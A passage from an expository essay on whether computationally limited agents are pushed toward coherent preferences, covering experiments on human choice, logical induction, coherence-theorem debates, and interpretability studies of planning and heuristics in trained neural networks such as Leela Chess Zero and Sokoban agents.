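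Suppose three options have these values on three attributes: A is (3, 2, 1), B is (2, 1, 3) and C is (1, 3, 2). Each adds up to 6. If *w* is 0.5, then when A is compared with B, A scores 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 and B scores 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. A wins because it has the higher value on two of the three attributes. For the same reason, B beats C and C beats A.

Discarding information in this way can help if noise enters after the values have been compared, while the person is adding them up. For example, if two options have attribute values that average 55 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 10, a person who adds up 12 samples of each without error picks the better option about 89% of the time. Selective integration with *w* at 0.5 lowers this to about 87%. But if independent noise with a standard deviation of 30 is added to each running total at every step, accuracy is about 65% with ordinary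 addition and about 76% with selective integration. Selective integration widens the gap between the totals, which makes the noise less likely to reverse their order.

Tsetsos and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The best *w* was zero without late noise and rose as they added more of it. The review *Noise in Cognition* supports the assumption that late noise exists, since sensory noise alone can't account for people's judgements.

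To find out whether people decide this way, Tsetsos and colleagues showed 28 participants two side-by-side streams of nine bars each and asked which was higher on average. On some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the higher bar in six of the nine pairs. In the three comparisons that made up a cycle, participants chose the stream that was higher more often 61%, 63% and 62% of the time. The effect remained when the bars were slowed to one pair per second, so the speed of the display was not the cause.

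In another experiment, the bars showed job candidates' scores on three attributes. Each of 21 participants saw the same three candidates many times. Eleven had significantly intransitive preferences by the main statistical test, and three by a stricter one. Tsetsos and colleagues think the stricter test misses real but modest effects.

They also fitted the model to each of the 93 people in their four experiments. People with more late noise tended to have a higher *w*, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.81. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* later found a correlation above 0.43 between *w* and noise in people's decisions. These correlations fit the idea that people adapt to their own noise, but do not prove it. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* attributes some poor judgements to people not allowing for such noise.

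The results show that an intransitive process can be more accurate than simple addition, but not that the best process must be intransitive. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both values equally might work better, but they doubt that brains can do this, because stronger signals use more energy. In the example above, tripling every value before the late noise enters raises accuracy to about 81% and keeps choices transitive.

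A transitive process can also do well without stronger signals. Suppose the person counts every value above 52.5 as 60 and every other value as 0. They then choose correctly about 76% of the time, the same as with selective integration, and use a weaker signal on average. The choices are transitive because an option's values count the same whatever the option is compared with. However, the person needs to know in advance roughly where to draw the line between high and low values. In this example, limited signal strength makes it worthwhile to lose some information but does not require intransitivity.

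The intransitivity in the experiments also did little harm. The options in each cycle had equal averages, so choosing the one that won more often lost nothing on average. The intransitivity would cost money only if someone charged for each swap, as the dean does in Gustafsson's money pump.

### When a computer does the remembering

The theories of Salant and Wilson assume that memory states are scarce. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether people simplify their decisions to use fewer memory states. Each participant played 20 games with two arms. The first arm they pulled always gave 65 points. The other gave the same amount throughout a game, which was equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points. Each pull had a one-in-ten chance of ending the game.

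The best policy is to try the other arm on the second pull, go back if it pays 0, and otherwise stay. This takes four states if the player picks the first arm at random, because the player must remember which arm came first and whether the other has paid 0. A player who always starts with the same arm needs only three states and earns just as much.

A 2022 manuscript by Banovetz and Oprea compares two groups of 60 people who played with the same payoffs and nearly the same instructions. The first group had to remember their own choices and the results, while the second could see on a computer what each arm had paid so far. It reports that 35% of the first group used an optimal rule, compared with 72% of the second. Among people who had made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions, the figures were 50% and 85%.

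Players also used fewer states when this did not lower their payoff. Among optimal players who did well on the quiz, 75% of those without the display used the three-state rule, while 79% of those with it used the four-state rule. Players are unlikely to start with the same arm every time by accident, so this is good evidence that they were avoiding the effort of tracking states.

The display might also have helped by drawing attention to the arm players had not yet tried. Banovetz and Oprea therefore gave a third group the display for ten games and then took it away. In the second half, 38% of this group switched to rules with fewer states, compared with 7% of people who kept the display. In a separate test, players without the display also had to remember a sequence of letters for another task. They took nearly twice as long over each decision but used much the same mix of rules, so general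 difficulty does not explain the results.

Anyone can remember three or four states, so the experiment measured the effort of using memory rather than a hard limit on it. A player who gives up some points to avoid effort may still be coherent, if utility depends on both. But avoiding effort can't explain all of the simple rules people used. The optimal rule earns an average of 735.5 points per game, and always pulling the same arm earns 650. Choosing an arm at random on every pull earns only 605, although it takes one state, the same as always pulling the same arm. Among people who understood the instructions well and played without the display, 27% seemed to choose at random.

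Banovetz and Oprea note that choosing at random took slightly less effort in their experiment. The letters that selected the arms changed at every pull, so a player who wanted a particular arm had to check which letter came first in the alphabet. Unless saving that small effort was worth 45 points, these players were making a clear mistake.

Hardly anyone used the best two-state rule either. That rule leaves the first arm with probability 0.19 on each pull and returns whenever the other arm yields 0, keeping no record of earlier returns. It scores about 692 points, roughly halfway between never exploring and playing optimally. Limited memory therefore explains why many people gave up the optimal rule, but not why they chose the simpler rules they did.

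## The case that limited agents are still pushed towards coherence

Salant's best two-state rule produces inconsistent choices because its machine has too little memory for anything better. But shortages of time and memory can also push an agent towards consistency. An agent that stores results to avoid recalculating them needs those results to agree with one another, and an agent that stores its preferences saves space if they form a single ranking.

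### Stored values that have to agree

A cache is a store of results that a program has already calculated. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) starts with a cache of Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell without looking at the rest of the cache that at least one is wrong.

Wentworth then applies the idea to an agent with a goal. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and on each of ten turns applies one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. Utility depends only on the final number. The player can work backwards from the last turn, storing for each number *n* and turn *t* the highest utility V(n, t) still within reach. This takes about 4,000 steps (100 numbers × 10 turns × 4 operations), whereas brute force would mean trying all 4^10 sequences of operations.

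The stored values must satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(n, t) = max V(f(n), t + 1), where f ranges over the four operations.

For example, the operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the value of 23 on turn 5 has to equal the largest of those four numbers' values on turn 6. If the equation holds everywhere and the final values match the utilities, the player gets the best possible result by always moving to the number with the highest stored value. Before the final turn, the equation is the same whatever the player wants, so an observer can check the cache for consistency without knowing the goal.

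An agent whose cache breaks the equation can still maximise a utility over final outcomes. For example, adding 5 to every value on turn 6 breaks the equation but leaves the ranking of the values unchanged, so the player makes the same choices as before. Wentworth concludes that no such agent maximises a utility over final outcomes, which is slightly too strong. A better test, which Wentworth applies next, is whether any consistent set of values would explain the agent's choices.

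Suppose an agent holds a cookie, a carrot or a pizza at time 1, and can either keep it or make one swap. It would swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If it swaps only for something of higher value, then at time 2 a carrot must be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza. This is impossible, because a cookie would then be worth more than itself. If the agent may also swap between things of equal value, its choices are possible only if all three are worth the same. With enough cycles among enough things, everything must be worth the same, and the agent's choices cannot serve any goal.

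The argument works only for goals that lie some way in the future. An agent that enjoys swapping could go round the cycle and get what it wants, and Wentworth notes that any set of stored values is consistent with some short-term utility. One commenter objected that many agents have both long-term and short-term goals, such as someone who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably along the way.

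Wentworth leaves out probability and approximation, though he expects a weaker form of the argument to hold with both. In the number game, it does hold with approximation. Suppose the final values are right and every earlier entry is within 0.1 of what the Bellman equation requires. Over ten turns, the errors can lower the starting number's stored value by at most 1 point and make the player's chosen path look at most 1 point better than it is. The player therefore finishes within 2 points of the best possible result. A few badly wrong entries may also do no harm if the player never reaches the numbers they concern.

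The argument also applies only to agents that store values. The simple rule that solves Zhu and colleagues' lamp puzzle makes coherent choices without storing any. An agent that relies on stored values but has too little memory for all of them has to compress them, and the compressed values may be inconsistent with each other.

### Rankings are short and easy to learn

Coherent preferences also take less space to write down, which favours them even in an agent that never plans. In 1996 the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked why so many of the relations we have words for, such as "taller than", are orderings. One of his answers was that an ordering lets a speaker single out any member of any group, for instance as the tallest or second tallest. In a cycle of three, each member beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no such description can single one out.

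Another of Rubinstein's answers was that orderings are easy to describe. A speaker can convey a ranking of ten options with only nine comparisons between neighbours, plus the information that the relation is transitive. An arbitrary set of preferences requires all 45 comparisons. Specifying the ranking takes about 22 bits, while specifying the arbitrary preferences takes 45. For 1,000 options, the figures are about 8,500 and 499,500 bits.

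The saving is larger when the agent must choose from menus of any size. Ten options make 1,013 menus with at least two options each, and storing an arbitrary choice for each menu takes about 2,290 bits. An agent that always picks its highest-ranked option still needs only about 22 bits to store the ranking.

Gil Kalai showed in 2003 that choice rules based on a ranking are also easy to learn from examples. Suppose a learner sees choices from menus drawn at random and adopts any ranking of the ten options that fits them all. By a standard bound from learning theory, after 181 examples it has at least a 95% chance of having found a ranking that predicts at least 90% of further choices. If the choices followed no rule, seeing some of them wouldn't help predict the rest. Evolution and training both have to find an agent's preferences from limited experience, which is a reason to expect them to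 find rankings.

These arguments favour storing a ranking but barely constrain how the agent uses it. The polite guest who always takes the second-best item is incoherent, yet the same 22 bits describe the guest's choices and the same 181 examples are enough to learn them. Salant's count of memory states, however, does favour taking the best item. Expected utility is a compact way to describe preferences over lotteries. With ten outcomes, eight numbers fix the agent's preferences over infinitely many lotteries. But some incoherent rules are shorter still. An agent that judges each lottery by its worst possible outcome needs only a ranking of the outcomes, and it violates the continuity axiom.

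### Coherent beliefs without logical omniscience

Expected-utility theory usually assumes that an agent can work out every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require the agent to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that has not calculated the digit and gives a 10% probability to its being a 7 is therefore incoherent.

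Such an agent is also open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Someone who has calculated the digit can buy or sell a bet on φ at the agent's price and be certain to profit. Every limited agent is therefore irrational if rationality requires avoiding all Dutch books.

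*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces this standard with one that a computer can meet. Its agent assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities each day. Each probability is the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day *n*, with a running time at most polynomial in *n*. A trader exploits the agent if, across all outcomes the prover has not yet ruled out, the trader's possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is an agent that no such trader can exploit.

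For example, suppose that on day *n* the agent prices the claim that the 2^n-th digit of π is a 7. (The example uses 2^n because a polynomial-time trader could calculate the *n*th digit itself.) If the price is always 15 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait until the prover settles it, and sell another. It gains 15 cents when the digit is not a 7 and loses 85 cents when it is. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader makes an average of 5 cents per share, and its total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts the digits any better.

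Traders also enforce consistency between claims. If the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 80 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of $1, without knowing which is true or even what the claim means. For pairs that an efficient program can list, the two prices must therefore approach a total of $1, even before the prover has settled the claims. Each claim's price also converges over time, and the prices in the limit satisfy the laws of probability.

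Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day, the algorithm combines the strategies of a growing list of traders, each with a budget, and searches for prices at which the combination makes almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond continuously to prices, with no sudden jump from buying to selling.

The guarantees don't constrain prices on any particular day, so an agent could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. The π example shows how long learning can take. If the prover settles digit *k* on day *k*, the trader's first four bets are settled by day 65,536, but its fifth isn't settled until day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. There is no general way to compute how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem, because that would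 make it possible to decide which sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the algorithm's running time unspecified, call it "abysmal", and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. Logical inductors also don't choose what to think about or how to act.

### Testing hypotheses that promise more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, deal with choices instead of beliefs. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

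- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its rewards in those tests fall further and further short of its promises in total.

Suppose that in round *t*, one option gives a reward of 1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1, and 0 otherwise. The other option always gives 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.6. By the first condition, the agent must also earn 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, the first option gives it only 0.5 on average, so it must choose the second option in almost every round. If the second option gave 0.4, the agent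 would have to learn to choose the first option instead.

More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option in each round that guarantees some reward, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection from schemes that extract money. If walking away is always a safe option, no sequence of offers can make the agent do worse than walking away in the long run. The guarantee doesn't prevent early losses. The agent also considers only the current reward, so it may not make a sacrifice now for a larger gain later.

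The agent runs an auction among its hypotheses. Each bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, so the agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round so it can bid again. In the paper's example, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(t × i²) in round *t*. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.4 and the tenth would earn 0.5. The tenth needs more than 0.4 to outbid the first, and saving that much takes about 10^17 rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√t × i²), saving it takes about 430 rounds, but the agent may overestimate its rewards over those rounds by an average of up to 0.15 per round, compared with less than 0.03 under the smaller allowance.

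This agent needs much less computing time than a logical inductor. If each hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent that covers every hypothesis within the limit can itself run within it.

Neither theory shows that the best program for a given machine is coherent. Logical induction makes beliefs coherent in the limit but doesn't cover choices. Bounded inductive rationality does, but Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some version of it would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

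### Pressure without a guarantee

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies twitching on the ground, for example, maximises expected utility if its utility is 1 when it makes exactly those twitches and 0 otherwise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued from this that we can't predict anything about how an AI system will act from coherence arguments.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an argument can show that some behaviour is more likely without ruling out the rest. Whether a creature's behaviour is coherent depends on its actual preferences, and an observer doesn't change those by inventing a utility function. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. If the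 program just wants a good membership and more money, it is paying $6 for what it could have had for $5, and so has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An agent may notice the waste and revise its own preferences, a designer or a selection process may favour more coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people make two choices between lotteries that together violate the independence axiom.

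The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions whether theorems support this pressure at all. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he finds that none of the usually cited results proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, establishes which preferences fit a utility function but doesn't cover dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on further assumptions about how the agent acts.

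Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. This is a gap in their preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar. A person with such a gap might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. They can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires them to act against their preferences, if their strict preferences are transitive, they know in advance which trades are coming, and they can reason backwards from the last one.

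A commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price, positive or negative, on every switch between two situations, and nobody can make a net profit by taking it through a cycle of switches. If the agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C to A. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

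Thornley's policy places an extra demand on a limited agent, which must remember the options it has turned down. An agent that ranks everything on one scale and accepts only improvements needs to know only what it holds now, because nothing it has turned down was better. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid remembering past options by trading only for things it strictly prefers, but it then misses some gains.

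Wentworth and Lorell describe such gains in *Why Not Subagents?* Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has preference gaps between anchovy and each of the others. The agent is equally likely to start with any of the three, and someone then offers to swap its pizza for one of the three at random. If the agent trades only for what it strictly prefers, it ends up with mushroom 2/9 of the time, anchovy 3/9 and pepperoni 4/9. If it commits in advance to accept anchovy for mushroom and pepperoni for anchovy, the chances become 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The chance of anchovy is the same, but a 1/9 chance has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which the agent prefers. When the two kinds of offer are not equally common, the agent can randomize which commitments it makes to keep the chance of anchovy the same.

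Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with preference gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them, although they don't claim a rigorous general proof. Their agent trades without looking ahead, so it can't make the necessary commitment itself. They suggest that a designer, evolution or training could make it instead, so the argument fits limited agents well. An agent with more foresight can protect itself in other ways. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans that lets an agent avoid sure losses while keeping its gaps. But the number of plans grows quickly, and twenty yes-or-no trades already allow about a million. Filling the gaps in advance may therefore be worth more to an agent that cannot plan than to one that can.

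### The choice of program and the program's choices

Whoever selects the bounded optimum has coherent preferences over programs by definition. The score V assigns a number to every program, so it ranks them completely and transitively. Because V is an average, ranking lotteries over programs by their expected score also satisfies independence and continuity. This is true however the chosen program behaves. For example, a designer who maximises the average payoff of a two-state machine picks Salant's rule, even though that rule makes inconsistent choices.

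Oesterheld and colleagues describe Russell and Subramanian's approach as moving the decision up a level, from the agent to its designer. Real designers also have limited time and may not find the best program. Coherence at the designer's level is therefore part of the definition of a bounded optimum, not evidence about any actual designer or about evolution.

The designer's score does let us measure the pressure on a program to be coherent, which depends on its environment, including the opponents in it. Suppose a program has circular preferences, and one episode in a thousand contains a dean like Gustafsson's who extracts $60 from it. Removing the cycle is then worth 6 cents per episode. If removing it takes up memory or time that would otherwise earn the program 10 cents per episode, the bounded optimum keeps the cycle. If others learn about the cycle and one episode in a hundred contains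 such a dean, removing it is worth 60 cents per episode, and the bounded optimum has no cycle.

### Opponents with the same limits

An opponent can profit from an inconsistency only by finding it. If a limited agent gives a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7, a logically omniscient bookmaker can take its money, but a bookmaker with the agent's limits can't tell which side of the bet to take.

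Equal computing power does not always protect an agent, however. Suppose a logical inductor could calculate its prices in polynomial time. A trader could then calculate them too, and bet on the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The trader would buy if the price was going to be below 50 cents, since the sentence would then be true, and sell otherwise, making at least 50 cents per share every day. A logical inductor must therefore take longer to run than the traders it resists.

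An opponent can also win without extra computing power if it created the problem. For example, it can multiply two large primes and offer bets on the last digit of the smaller one. If factoring is hard, the agent can't work out the digit, but the opponent already knows it. The theorem about logical inductors doesn't cover such secrets, because the algorithm sees every trader's strategy before it sets its prices. In practice, an agent can decline to bet against someone who may know the answer.

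The violations in Camara's trilemma are harder to turn into a money pump. Take the agent that uses the greedy algorithm on large menus but compares pairs directly. An opponent who finds a better combination than the algorithm chose can sell it to the agent for a fee, but the agent gains from the deal too. To run a pump, the opponent would have to lead the agent back to the worse combination. The agent can prevent this by swapping only when the new combination's score, minus any fee, is higher than the score of what it holds. Its score then rises with every swap, so it never returns to a combination it gave up. It still misses some gains, but an opponent with the same limits may miss them too, unless the opponent planted them.

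Inconsistencies caused by limited memory are easier to exploit. Anyone who controls the end of the list can make Salant's two-state rule produce a worse choice without any difficult calculation.

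## What trained neural networks of fixed size have learned

Trained neural networks have limited memory and computation. Each has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that serve as its memory, and most designs do the same amount of computation for every input. Researchers can read and change a network's internal activity and see whether its output changes.

However, nothing guarantees that a trained network is a bounded optimum, meaning the best that a network of its size could do. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Nobody can check every alternative, because a network with 109 million 16-bit parameters has about 2^(1.7 billion) possible settings. There may be no efficient way to find the best settings either, at least in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest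 proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three neurons, with any number of inputs, can fit a given set of examples.

A trained network can perform far worse than the best program that would fit in it. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips the lights around it and the aim is to reach a target pattern. On a 4 × 5 board, a small network that applies the same block of layers ten times solved 72% of puzzles. A conventional network with about five times as many parameters and twice the computation solved 0.3%. The larger network could almost certainly have held a better program, but training didn't produce it.

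Trained networks can show what is possible at a given size, but not what is best. If a network plans and does well, planning is feasible at that size, and if one does well using only heuristics, planning isn't necessary for that score. In either case, the best network of the same size might work differently.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Playing this way, it has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

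Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the later rook move. Leela has a separate set of activations (internal values) for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measure how much less likely Leela became to choose the right move.

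Replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move, here h4, had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, the average change was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle, the average change would lower it only to 37%. One connection in the network carries information from the square of the second move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could read the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

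In these positions, Leela stores information about future moves and uses it to choose the current one. The puzzles were specially selected, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this behavior depends heavily on the position.

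Heuristics in the same network can override the look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's choice at an earlier layer was the winning move but its final choice was not. The look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, but 87% required a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. Adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations, chosen to reduce the effect of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice, recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

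On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. It requires almost no extra computation, so a network of Leela's size can solve more puzzles than the trained one does. Leela may still be close to the best network of its size for ordinary games, where sacrifices are rarer and a preference for safety usually helps.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull boxes back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game, and its training didn't reward it for predicting what would happen next.

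Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read, from the agent's activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Put together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent used these routes, they built 200 levels with a short and a long way round, and changed the activations to mark the short way as one the agent would never take. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long way in 98.8% of the levels, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In 200 levels that tested box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. When the agent had to stand still for its first five steps, its internal plans came closer to what it later did, which suggests that it used the time to search.

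Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Its memory consists of 96 grids, each with one value per square, and 59 of them hold planned routes. Erasing what these 59 had carried over from the previous step caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved. The drop was 41.3% when the same was done to a random 37 of the route grids, and 10.5% for the 37 grids that don't hold routes. The weights that connect the grids encode how each move changes a position. The network uses them to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and it removes the last few steps of a route that runs into an obstacle.

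This agent has part of a world model in the most demanding sense, because it stores the model and uses it to plan. The network applies the same small sets of weights at every square, so the model is compact and reusable, as the argument from scarce memory implies it should be. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4.

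The network's design partly explains this result. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it repeats its computation several times before each move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more conventional network and in a second game. They leave open whether an agent with a general design would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

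*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigates how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. The main model, Llama3-8B, represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it has to produce the whole answer in one pass. For each of the four arithmetic operations, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns.

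One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. If another makes numbers ending in 8 more likely, only 158, 168 and 178 are made more likely by both, and further rules can narrow these to 158. Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules that apply to the same problems partly make up for the loss. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, silencing the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training Nikankin and colleagues examined.

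They call this method a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorised answers. The result is good evidence that training can find heuristics where an exact method exists, but limits on memory or time probably don't explain why. A table of every addition with a total of 1,000 or less has 501,501 rows and takes about 5 million bits, while the 3,200 neurons for addition have tens of millions of weights, although those neurons may serve other purposes too. Networks with a fixed number of layers also have enough time to compute addition and multiplication exactly, since addition is in AC⁰ and multiplication is in TC⁰. A likelier explanation is that arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns from, and a method that is usually right leaves little error for further training to remove.

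### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions. The researchers then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet, which a system that used Newton's mechanics should find easy. They searched for a formula that described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one of the two bodies. When they ran the search on a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

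They found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. After extra training to reproduce the board, a network often got the board wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the right legal moves. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This roughly fits Nayebi's theorem about memory, which allows an agent to merge any histories that its tests don't distinguish. Predicting legal moves requires knowing only part of the board, and predicting orbits requires knowing only their geometry, which Johannes Kepler described before Newton explained it. The network also can't affect the planets, so the orbit task never requires it to predict the consequences of an action.

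Partial knowledge of this kind can fail suddenly outside the training range. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks that search for sequences of moves that lead a network to propose an illegal move. Networks trained on more data resisted the attacks better, but many became extremely unreliable on sequences longer than the training maximum of 150 steps. A network that tracked the state of the board should not fail at that point.

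The same general type of network can learn Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how far back the network's input reached.

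With a long view of the past, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve. With a short one, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force. The reason is that two recent positions are enough if one also has the law of gravity. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

2r − r′ − GM(Δt)² × r/|r|³,

where r is the present position measured from the sun, r′ is the previous one, and GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. A network that can see many points can do without the last term by fitting a curve. This result supports the view that scarce memory favours models, because restricting what the network could remember led it to the more reusable description. It concerns prediction rather than action, however, and the restriction was on how much of the past the network could see, not on its number of parameters.

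Agents built around an explicit world model don't always need an accurate one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three designs on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each design learns a compressed description of its situation and a rule for how actions change it. The researchers used the rule to predict the results of a recorded series of actions, then compared the predictions with the descriptions the network produced from what actually happened. Two of the designs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, scored well even when their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. Both also learn a policy, which may make up for the model's errors. The third, LeWM, chooses its actions only by planning with its model, so it needed accurate predictions to score well, and its predictions often weren't accurate enough.

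### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a network that learned from the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish and plays without a search program of its own. Both sides can cite it. Those who favour heuristics can point out that the network does a fixed, modest amount of computation per move and that nobody built it to compare future positions. On the other side, Ruoss and colleagues call memorisation futile in chess because there are far too many positions, so the network must have found regularities that apply to positions it has never seen. The evaluations it learned from also depended on a complete model of the rules, as the entries in an endgame tablebase do.

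Evidence from Leela suggests that a network without a search program may instead do a little searching inside its layers. Leela's network also learned from search, since it was trained to predict which moves a search would examine most. Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela's network and the one trained by Ruoss and colleagues have similar architectures and may share a tension between look-ahead and heuristics, but evidence from inside one network doesn't establish what happens inside the other. The strong play of the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues shows that playing well doesn't require an external search. Whether it requires an internal one remains open until someone runs similar tests on that network.

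More search time still improves play. With enough of it, the full Leela engine finds the winning moves that its network discards, so playing from the network alone trades some strength for speed.

### Changing size and thinking time

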